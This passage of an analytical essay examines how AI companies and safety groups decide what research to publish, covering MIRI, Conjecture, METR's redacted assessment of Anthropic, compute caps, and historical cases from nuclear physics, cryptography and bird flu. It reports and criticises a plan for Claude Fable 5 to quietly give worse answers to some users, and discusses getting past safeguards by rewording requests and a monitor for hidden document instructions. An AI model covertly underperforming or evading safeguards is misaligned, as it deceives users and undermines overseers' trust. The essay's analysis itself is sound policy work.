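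Anthropic appears to be less open about some other safety research. A critic on a specialist forum counted only about five safety papers from the company so far in 2024, though the count left out most of the 13 entries the interpretability team put on its website that year. Anthropic's leaders had said in interviews that the company published its safety research, but the critic found no formal commitment to do so and suspected it was withholding work on making models resist attacks and on preventing misuse. If the critic was right about the withheld work, Anthropic treats interpretability differently from safety research that improves its products directly.

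### What missing papers can show

Nobody outside a company knows how many results it could have published. The list of 19 entries from 2025 would look the same whether Anthropic's interpretability team completed 20 projects that year and withheld 5% of them, or completed 57 and withheld two-thirds.

A missing paper is better evidence when people had good reason to expect one. If a company describes its internal audit of each new model for three years and then stops without explanation, something has probably changed, although it might only be that the person who wrote the reports has left. Testimony from researchers is better still, because they know what they submitted and what happened to it. Without the seven scientists' testimony, the public would have had little evidence of the DeepMind embargo, since readers can't usually tell that a paper was held back for six months.

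Counting papers can also mislead. A 2026 study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University covered all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion at some point up to 2025. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"), over half of the companies had never produced a paper whose first or corresponding author worked for them. It also reports that OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations in the data, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

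The study counted journal articles, conference papers and preprints, but not company blogs or technical reports, so it would miss anything Anthropic publishes only on its own website. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face said that the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results. By that standard, an informal update with working code is more useful than a conference paper about a private model.

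Even if outsiders knew that a company had withheld a result, they would seldom know why. A company would keep a more efficient training method secret whether it feared faster AI progress or simply wanted to stay ahead. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out that drug companies can publish and rely on patents, while AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but its competitors pay nothing to use it.

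Some results separate the two motives better than others.

| Result | A company worried about capabilities would | A company protecting its profits would |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | withhold it | withhold it |
| A weakness in its own product | publish it once it is safe to do so | withhold it |
| A safeguard that competitors lack | share it, at least with other developers | withhold it |

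The reported treatment of papers that cast Gemini in a bad light fits the last column. The safeguard is a harder case, because attackers might study a published defence to defeat it. Anthropic's critic suggested sharing such methods privately with other laboratories instead. A company that did so would give up its commercial advantage and keep most of the security benefit. Private sharing would therefore be good evidence of the company's motives, but the public would not see it.

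Secrecy can also have more mundane causes. Another participant in the same discussion had heard that Anthropic had too few people qualified to approve papers that were probably harmless but not obviously so. This is hearsay, but any careful review would have this problem, because the people best able to judge a result are usually busy with their own research. Companies' motives are just as hard to separate in their dealings with outside testers. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over evaluators' publications to protect trade secrets.

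### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

Two smaller organisations wrote down much more detailed reasons for secrecy. The first was MIRI, where Soares works. Its research in 2018 was mostly theoretical and did not focus on neural networks. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme response it had seen to worries about openness in AI.

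MIRI's main difficulty was that it couldn't predict what its ideas would lead to. It illustrated this with two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes an upper and a lower bound for each result, which shows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and an equivalent discovery about AI would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though an engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. MIRI thought its own work might turn out like either, and that it could take years to find out which, so it wanted long delays before publishing.

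Interpretability has the same problem, as the influence of induction heads on H3 showed.

MIRI also believed that secrecy would make its researchers more productive. Some of them avoided promising lines of thought because they would have had to consider the dangers before mentioning an idea to anyone. They said they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. The policy let them share ideas with colleagues and worry about the consequences only before wider release. They would also not have to spend time explaining half-formed ideas to strangers. The benefit is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the researchers' own impressions.

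These reasons show that even a nonprofit with nothing to sell can have mixed motives for secrecy. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who shared its interests, and called this a real drawback. It allowed exceptions, including for one researcher whose whole agenda remained public. Outsiders can't judge research they haven't seen, so it is hard to weigh the policy's benefits against its drawbacks. In 2018 MIRI had said that it was not trying to influence the wider field, but the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* described a turn to policy and public outreach. By then its secret research had evidently not solved the alignment problem, and no public research had either.

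Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its own rules in July 2022. Its founders had found dangerous information hard to handle at EleutherAI, an open research community, which continued to work in public. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of highly capable AI, and sorts projects into three levels:

- Secret information is only for people named on a written list.
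- Private information is for particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation.
- Public information is for anyone.

Conjecture's rules also covered techniques that were already published. If Conjecture used one to train networks faster, its employees were not to reveal this, because the news might draw attention to the technique. The rule also protected Conjecture's business, since a competitor would like to know which techniques it found useful.

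Conjecture supported its rules with a short calculation. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability q, and they act independently, the chance that all n people do so is qⁿ. With 30 people, this is 74% if q is 99%, 21% if q is 95%, and 4% if q is 90%. If q is 95%, restricting a secret to five people raises the chance from 21% to 77%. This is a strong argument for short lists, even when everybody is trustworthy.

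The same arithmetic works against publication. An employee who wanted to start a secret project needed only to ask, and the company's chief executive had to justify a refusal. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If each of five members independently had a 90% chance of approving a harmless finding, all five would approve it only 59% of the time, before any outsider had seen it. A rule that requires everyone's consent will keep many harmless results private, which may be acceptable for a company that expects a leak to be catastrophic but would be very harmful to a whole field.

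Not every small group withholds its methods. Goodfire's business is interpretability, yet it published the details of its method for using a model's features as rewards. Publishing may benefit such a company more than secrecy would, because it demonstrates the expertise the company sells.

### Four audiences for a finding

Companies' rules usually treat publication as a choice between yes and no. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed something more flexible in 2023. Under differential publishing, a researcher chooses how widely to share each result by how much it helps safety and how much it helps capabilities. They described a ladder of four audiences, each larger than the last:

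1. In private circulation, the researcher sends a document to a few people who will benefit from it and keep it confidential. Newcomers to the field seldom belong to such a circle.
2. A post on a specialist forum, such as the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about safety.
3. A paper on arXiv, a free online archive, reaches academics, who rarely treat a blog post as research.
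4. A paper at a major conference brings prestige and the widest and most varied readership.

Most of the direct benefit to safety comes from a fairly small number of researchers who work on similar problems, and the first two steps already reach many of them. The higher steps attract newcomers and criticism and help academic careers, but they also reach many more readers whose main interest is capabilities. A researcher can always move to a higher step later but can't return to a lower one.

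Under the publishing rule, the choice depends on the finding. Suppose a foundational finding explains how transformers store so many features and would let engineers cut computing costs tenfold. It would speed up capabilities by 12 months if anyone used it, and nobody else is likely to discover it within that time. A routine finding describes one more circuit, such as the one that matches a plural noun with a plural verb, and would speed up capabilities by at most 0.1 months. The weight k on faster capabilities is again 3. All the numbers are invented, and the table gives benefits and harms in months of safety progress.

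| Audience | Chance that a developer uses it | Foundational: benefit | Foundational: harm | Routine: benefit | Routine: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private circulation | 1% | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Specialist forum | 5% | 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| arXiv | 15% | 1.8 | 5.40 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Conference | 20% | 2.0 | 7.20 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

The foundational finding should circulate only privately, because the harm exceeds the benefit at every other step. The routine finding should go all the way to a conference, where its benefit exceeds its harm by the most. In practice, developers would probably try harder to use the foundational finding, which would increase the contrast.

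The second step of the ladder is the least secure. Conjecture classed specialist forums as fully public, which seems right for a dangerous finding, since one reader at an AI company would be enough for it to reach developers. A popular post can also spread far beyond its intended readers. After Nanda described his grokking research in a Twitter thread, it circulated widely among academics who study interpretability. A forum is a sensible middle step for results that are mildly useful to developers, but not for those that must be kept from them.

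Private circulation carries a risk of leaks, as Conjecture's calculation shows. If the circle has 20 members and each has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance of a leak is 64%. If a leak gives developers the same 5% chance of using the finding as a forum post would, without helping more safety researchers, the expected harm rises from 0.36 to about 1.3 months. This is more than the benefit of 1.0, so the researcher should tell fewer people or nobody. If each member is 99% reliable, the expected harm is about 0.6 months, and sharing is worthwhile again.

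In the discussion of the ladder, one participant wanted to make such circles safer with a private version of the forum. Authors would choose their readers, who would sign a promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission. The participant was not confident this would work, and their best suggestion for independent researchers was to keep results within a single group. Another participant thought interpretability researchers had the opposite problem of sending too few papers to conferences.

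Researchers also need help deciding which step is right. Hobbhahn and Chan advised anyone unsure to ask a more senior colleague, and told beginners not to worry much, because a first project done without a mentor is very unlikely to be dangerous. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and a majority wanted institutions to review research for potential harms before publication. The survey, published in 2021, asked about harms in general, so it gives little idea of how many would accept a review that could stop a harmless-looking paper because it might help someone build a stronger model.

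## Decisions in 2026 that had to separate safety research from capabilities research

Written policies rarely require a company to show where safety research ends and capabilities research begins, but Anthropic had to draw that line twice in 2026. It did so first when it limited what customers could do with a new model, and again when outside evaluators wanted to publish evidence about the speed of its research. In November, two pairs of researchers tried to define capabilities work precisely enough for an auditor to measure it, because they want to limit how much computing power companies use for it.

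### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. One paragraph described a limit on requests for help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software behind a model's main training run), systems for training across many machines, and chip design for machine learning. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that enforcing this ban through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

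This limit would be invisible to users. When Fable's safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answered and the user saw a notice. For requests about frontier development, Fable itself would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways to do this: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors to the activations, and giving the model a small amount of extra training. Interpretability researchers mostly use steering vectors to study a model or correct its behaviour, but Anthropic planned to use them to make a model less useful to particular people.

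Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The effect would not have been negligible for those organisations. The limit would have affected at least 30% of their requests if they sent an average amount of traffic, and at least 3% if they sent ten times the average.

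Complaints began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that medical researchers would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

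Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Under the new rule, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees this every time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. By this account, Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false alarms.

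A hidden safeguard is harder to get around than a visible one. If each rewording of a forbidden request has a 10% chance of getting past a visible safeguard, somebody who tries 20 rewordings has an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and will know which one. With a hidden safeguard, the same person has to judge whether any succeeded from the quality of the 20 answers. But Anthropic had announced the limit in a public document, so a determined rival would have known to compare Fable's answers with another model's. People who had not read the document were the most likely to be misled.

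Anthropic changed only the secrecy of its restrictions on help with frontier development. The restrictions remain, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop that category of refusals entirely.

### Whether the limit covered interpretability

An interpretability researcher could not tell from Anthropic's examples whether the limit applied to her work. The examples do not include studying a model's internals. But training a sparse autoencoder on a large open model requires software that collects billions of activations and spreads the training over many chips, and a classifier could easily misclassify this software as infrastructure for a new language model. If Fable gave her a slow or faulty program, she would not know whether Anthropic had weakened the answer or Fable had made an ordinary mistake. She might also abandon a good idea because the program made her experiment fail.

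Under the visible rule, she now learns at once that a safeguard has flagged her request, and can rephrase it or use another model. She still can't predict which requests will be flagged, and it may happen more often, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

The hidden version also complicated Anthropic's own safety testing. In changes to its *System Card* (2026) dated 11 June, Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under the earlier safeguards and specified that certain concerns about the model's welfare applied only to that version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists these changes in full. Changing a model's activations or weights makes it slightly different from the model the company tested, and might affect more than its skill at building training software. Passing the request to Opus 4.8 avoids this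 problem because Opus 4.8 is a separate model.

### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic's other decision concerned how fast it was improving its own models. METR, one of the groups that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

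In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

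The unredacted evidence supports a much less definite conclusion. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

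The purpose of METR's project was safety research, but its evidence described how one company does capabilities research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. As a hypothetical example, suppose this analysis showed that AI agents had removed the shortage of programmers, leaving a shortage of chips for experiments. A government would want to know this to judge whether progress could speed up further, and a rival could use it to decide whether to buy chips or hire people. Any version useful to the government would also help the rival. The overall figure of 2, by contrast, conveys the danger without indicating how to reproduce the speed-up.

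Some of what Anthropic initially left out is harder to justify in this way. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but described it as less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. These qualifications would have taught a rival nothing useful, but they mattered for safety because a doubling was close to the point where Anthropic had promised to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic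 had the right to redact any non-public information from the review and, to its credit, let that conclusion stand.

Anthropic then refused to show the missing evidence to legislators. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked about the basis for the redactions. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's reply of 4 December, states that the information is highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. A committee of MPs does not train models, so the information could help another developer only if it leaked or the committee published it. Anthropic might reasonably fear both, but the letter doesn't explain why a confidential reading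 would be too dangerous. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, which would test the same point.

### What outside evaluators may publish

The redactions were heavier than in METR's previous joint exercise, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026. In that exercise, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts as collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The difference in redactions probably has more to do with the subject than with the disclosure terms, because evidence about how agents speed up research could help a rival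 far more than evidence that an agent might misbehave.

In autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer-term arrangements with outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, the company can't veto reports by the METR staff who work there, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

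Redaction is less damaging because METR may disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, a reader of the November assessment would have mistaken the benchmark index for METR's main reason. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

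Delaying publication of a finding is often better than redacting it permanently, because other developers will discover many things for themselves. For example, a finding might speed up capabilities by 12 months, but others will make it in six months anyway. If k is 3 and the chance that somebody uses the finding is 50%, the publishing rule gives a harm of 9 for immediate release. Publishing four months later would bring the finding forward by only two months, which reduces the harm to 3. The delay also reduces the benefit to safety, though probably by less if the evidence concerns a lasting danger. A company can also use a delay for its own convenience, for example to hold back an awkward report until after a product launch.

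In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that an evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for the evidence. She argues that developers learn about one another's safety practices mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. This makes redaction difficult, since competitors can learn about capabilities from public documents just as well as they can learn about safety. She adds that outside scientists need the evidence to judge the risk themselves, and that everyone needs it to judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly to the company. She accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property, and thinks METR came close to full transparency in its report on the Hugging Face incident.

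### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Goodfire's position is more complicated than METR's because its business is interpretability and OpenAI may buy it. Goodfire and OpenAI have discussed an acquisition or partnership in recent months, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. During the talks, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee who argues that single neurons are mostly understandable.

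The report of Altman's interest doesn't establish what he wants the research for. If Cammarata is right, OpenAI could build monitors from its models' existing neurons, without first training large autoencoders. It could also find faults in a model more quickly, or reward the model for what its neurons indicate, as Goodfire did with features to reduce hallucinations. OpenAI would probably value all of these uses. The talks show that the head of a leading developer thinks interpretability is worth his attention, which is some evidence against the view that it has no practical value.

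As an OpenAI subsidiary, Goodfire would have less need to advertise its expertise by publishing its methods, which could change what the public learns. It would also be hard to regard Goodfire as an independent assessor of OpenAI. Even unfinished talks give an assessor hoping for a sale a reason to avoid embarrassing the buyer, though there is no evidence that this incentive has affected Goodfire's work.

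### Defining capabilities activities

The proposals of November 2026 need a sharper boundary between safety and capabilities research than either of Anthropic's decisions did, because they would limit how much computing a company uses for capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies record every job that runs on their chips, classify each as capabilities or non-capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In its example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, other research rises from 4% to 11%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The paper estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

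They count computing as "capabilities" if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Under this definition, training an interpretability probe to detect lies would normally be exempt from the cap, but an interpretability study that also showed how to shrink the KV cache would count toward it. The wording is not quite consistent, because they also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" capabilities externalities, which allows for some. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use exempt computing in ways that have large effects on capabilities.

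Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They want to exempt some work, including "narrow safety activities", so that companies can use their remaining computing for safety and keep giving outsiders access to models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than exempt useful capabilities work. They also think it is unimportant how activities that need little computing are classified. On these principles, building a particular detector should be exempt, but a broad study of how transformers work would have a much weaker claim to exemption. Much interpretability work would barely affect the total computing counted, since a steering vector takes only a few runs of a model.

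### One project under both definitions

A hypothetical team maps which attention heads in a large model fetch information from far back in a text. The map leads to a monitor that flags when an AI agent obeys an instruction hidden in a document it was only supposed to summarise. Engineers can also use the map to find heads that never look far back and drop most of those heads' cache, which makes the model faster, much as *DuoAttention* does. The team uses 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour).

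| Part of the project | GPU-hours | Larsen and Dean | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the heads | 60,000 | capabilities, once the cache rule is known | probably capabilities, but arguable |
| Training the monitor | 10,000 | not capabilities | exempt as narrow safety work |
| Testing the smaller cache | 30,000 | capabilities | capabilities |

The mapping is hard to classify because it served both safety and capabilities research, and nobody knew this while it was running. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the totals every two weeks. If the team thinks of the cache rule two months later, the company will already have reported the 60,000 hours as safety research, and under a definition based on effects, that figure would be wrong. Westover and Sheffield don't intend their definition to predict which activities will improve capabilities, so an auditor could classify the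 mapping by the kind of work it was and not revise the decision later. That would be easier to administer, but some discoveries useful for capabilities would count as safety research.

An effects-based rule also gives the team a reason not to mention the cache, because the mapping counts towards the cap only if somebody does. Similar studies would then have to compete with the company's main training runs for the same limited computing. A manager might favour narrow detectors over studies of how the model works, even if the studies would do more for safety. A compromise based on Gan's model would count each unit of safety computing as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Applied to the mapping alone, this would add 12,000 hours to the capabilities total instead of 60,000 or none, but somebody would have to estimate the fraction for each type of work.

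Larsen and Dean's main check against mislabelling is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing each uses. A project that uses 10% of the exempt computing has a 96% chance of appearing in a given list, while one that uses 0.1% has a 3% chance. This is a sensible way to catch a large training run disguised as safety research, but it will usually miss a small interpretability project, even one with valuable results.

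The project's size is a poor guide to its effect. A company with a million chips has 336 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and the project uses 0.03% of them. If the company uses 19% of its computing to serve customers and the new cache saves 5% of that, it saves 3.2 million GPU-hours every two weeks, or 32 times what the project used. A cap would stop the company from moving all the savings into capabilities research, but the faster model could still make the permitted research more productive, and the company could still publish the cache rule for everyone else to use.

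Another way to slow progress is to restrict which models may do AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a rule that would let companies use only models that are, for example, several months old. They judge compute caps to be about as good as this rule or slightly better, and a combination to be best if politics allowed it. Evan Hubinger prefers limits on internal use. Such limits avoid the need to classify every job as safety or capabilities research, but companies would still have to decide whether an interpretability team may use the newest model. Denying access would deprive safety researchers of their best assistant, but the same assistant could also help them find another result like the cache rule.

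### Safety reasons and competitive reasons

Howard's objection to the Fable limit was the most specific version of a wider suspicion that companies use safety to justify what is good for business. Anthropic's terms of service gave that suspicion some support, because they had banned using Claude to develop competing models before Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban would make the world safer. The limit also applied only to people outside Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so the limit would have hurt them less than small laboratories and universities, which are unlikely to be the first to build dangerous AI.

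Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict frontier development, even if they combined concern about safety with a wish to stay ahead, and that its mistake was hiding the restriction. That is a fair judgement of what a company may do with its product. But the restriction, like a withheld training method, is no evidence of which motive Anthropic would put first if the two conflicted.

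The METR assessment comes closer to such a conflict, because publishing it brought questions from Parliament and calls for a subpoena. Anthropic could have avoided both by not inviting METR in. But publication may also have helped the company. Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before it released Fable. Investors may like to learn that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, especially if its competitors can't find out how. Concern about either safety or the share price could therefore lead a company to publish the conclusion and redact the method.

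METR's agreement lets it report whether a redaction affected its findings. If evaluators with full access could also give an opinion on whether the missing material would speed up a rival, readers could better tell which redactions had a safety justification and which protected only trade secrets. Companies might resist, since an evaluator who called a redaction unnecessary would invite demands to reverse it.

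Limits on computing are harder to use as a disguise because they restrict the company that accepts them, but they do not remove the advantage of being ahead. Under a 15% cap, a company with two million chips could use 300,000 for capabilities research, still four times the 75,000 that a rival with 500,000 chips could use.

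## How biology, nuclear physics, cryptography and computer security decide what to publish

Anthropic and METR had only months to work out what outsiders could learn about the speed of the company's research. Older fields have spent decades on similar problems. Nuclear physicists censored themselves in 1940, academic cryptographers held a conference in 1977 despite a legal warning, and biologists argued for half a year over two papers on bird flu. All three groups did dual-use research, which can be used to protect or to harm. People who look for software flaws have to decide what to publish so often that they follow a routine that includes a deadline.

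### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could sustain itself and might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had thought about such a chain reaction since 1933 and wanted physicists to keep their results from Germany. The historian Weart reconstructs in *Scientists with a secret* how his effort to keep results secret failed and later succeeded.

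In March, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University found that fission releases about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and then asked the journal to hold them. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality but accepted the majority's wish. Szilard's group proposed that journals receive papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would read the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

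Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused to join the secrecy agreement. He disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement. If others published first, his team might lose funding for research on nuclear power. Nobody of Fermi's standing had asked him to join, and an inaccurate news release led him to believe that Americans had already announced the key result. Szilard explained the error by telegram, but Joliot published anyway, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy. The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

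Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. Columbia withheld Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. German scientists later mismeasured the absorption, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the rare alternative, deuterium. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting the element now called plutonium, although he hadn't realised that it described the easiest route to a bomb. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley did publish the first step of that route, because they had not connected their work with fission.

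Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to set up a review. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about printing. He usually circulated these to a committee of five other scientists, then told the editors whether to print them. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would not lose credit. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, calls the arrangement very successful and emphasises that it was purely voluntary.

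Since Joliot's refusal, Germany had invaded France, so physicists cared less about being first. Breit also worked through journal editors, who could stop a paper without persuading every laboratory. Some of the withheld results were hard to obtain independently. Anyone could guess that carbon might work, but the Germans needed an accurate measurement to confirm it.

After the war, three leading physicists debated by letter when to release the withheld papers, according to APS News (2024). For later work, Congress gave the decision to the government in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the act, information about how to make nuclear weapons or the material for them is secret from the moment somebody produces it, unless the government releases it. The 1954 version still applies in 2026 and covers private researchers as well as government ones. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine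 *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

### The cryptographers' symposium of 1977

Cryptography, the study of codes that keep messages secret, had no equivalent law. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long dominated the field. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish their own strong methods. Stanford CIS explains that the researchers expected private companies to need these methods as society came to depend on computers, while the NSA feared that public knowledge of them would severely hamper its intelligence work.

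In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing work on cryptography might break weapons export rules. Journalists soon discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead, but some professors presented their graduate students' papers for them so that their universities would provide legal support. The government took no action. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that the NSA's director denied trying to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

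The government did intervene elsewhere. That October the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. The patent office ordered him to keep it secret, then withdrew the order within a few months after the university protested. The NSA also asked Congress to limit publication by law. When this failed, the agency set up a voluntary system in which researchers sent it their papers before publication, according to The Encryption Compendium, an online guide to the history of encryption policy.

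The system resembled Breit's committee, but here the reviewers and authors had different goals. Breit's reviewers were scientists who shared the authors' fear of Germany. Cryptography researchers wanted codes that nobody could break, but they sent their papers for advice to the NSA, which wanted foreign governments to use codes it could break.

Export rules gave the government another way to restrict academic work. They covered technical data as well as devices, and officials applied them even to scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists this among several practices that caused conflict with universities. But businesses needed encryption, several courts treated computer code as protected speech, and the government relaxed its export rules around 2000. In 2026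 researchers can publish papers on cryptography without asking for permission. People who post encryption code online have to notify the US government only if the code uses non-standard methods.

Secrecy would probably not have lasted much longer anyway. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician working for British intelligence, invented a form of RSA encryption in 1973 and kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT invented it independently in 1977. Publication also made encryption stronger, because outsiders could find the weak methods. Cryptographers designing a cipher assume that an attacker knows everything about it except the key, so they have little to lose by letting everyone test it.

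### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam mutated the virus and let it evolve in ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, put one mutated H5N1 gene into a milder virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects to learn how bird flu might start to spread between people. When planning them, it paid close attention to laboratory safety but hardly considered whether the results would be safe to publish.

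The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, received the manuscripts that October. In November the board recommended that journals print the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how this compromise collapsed. Export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Redaction also threatened a new international agreement to share flu samples, because officials in countries with outbreaks, such as Indonesia, thought it sounded like a refusal to share.

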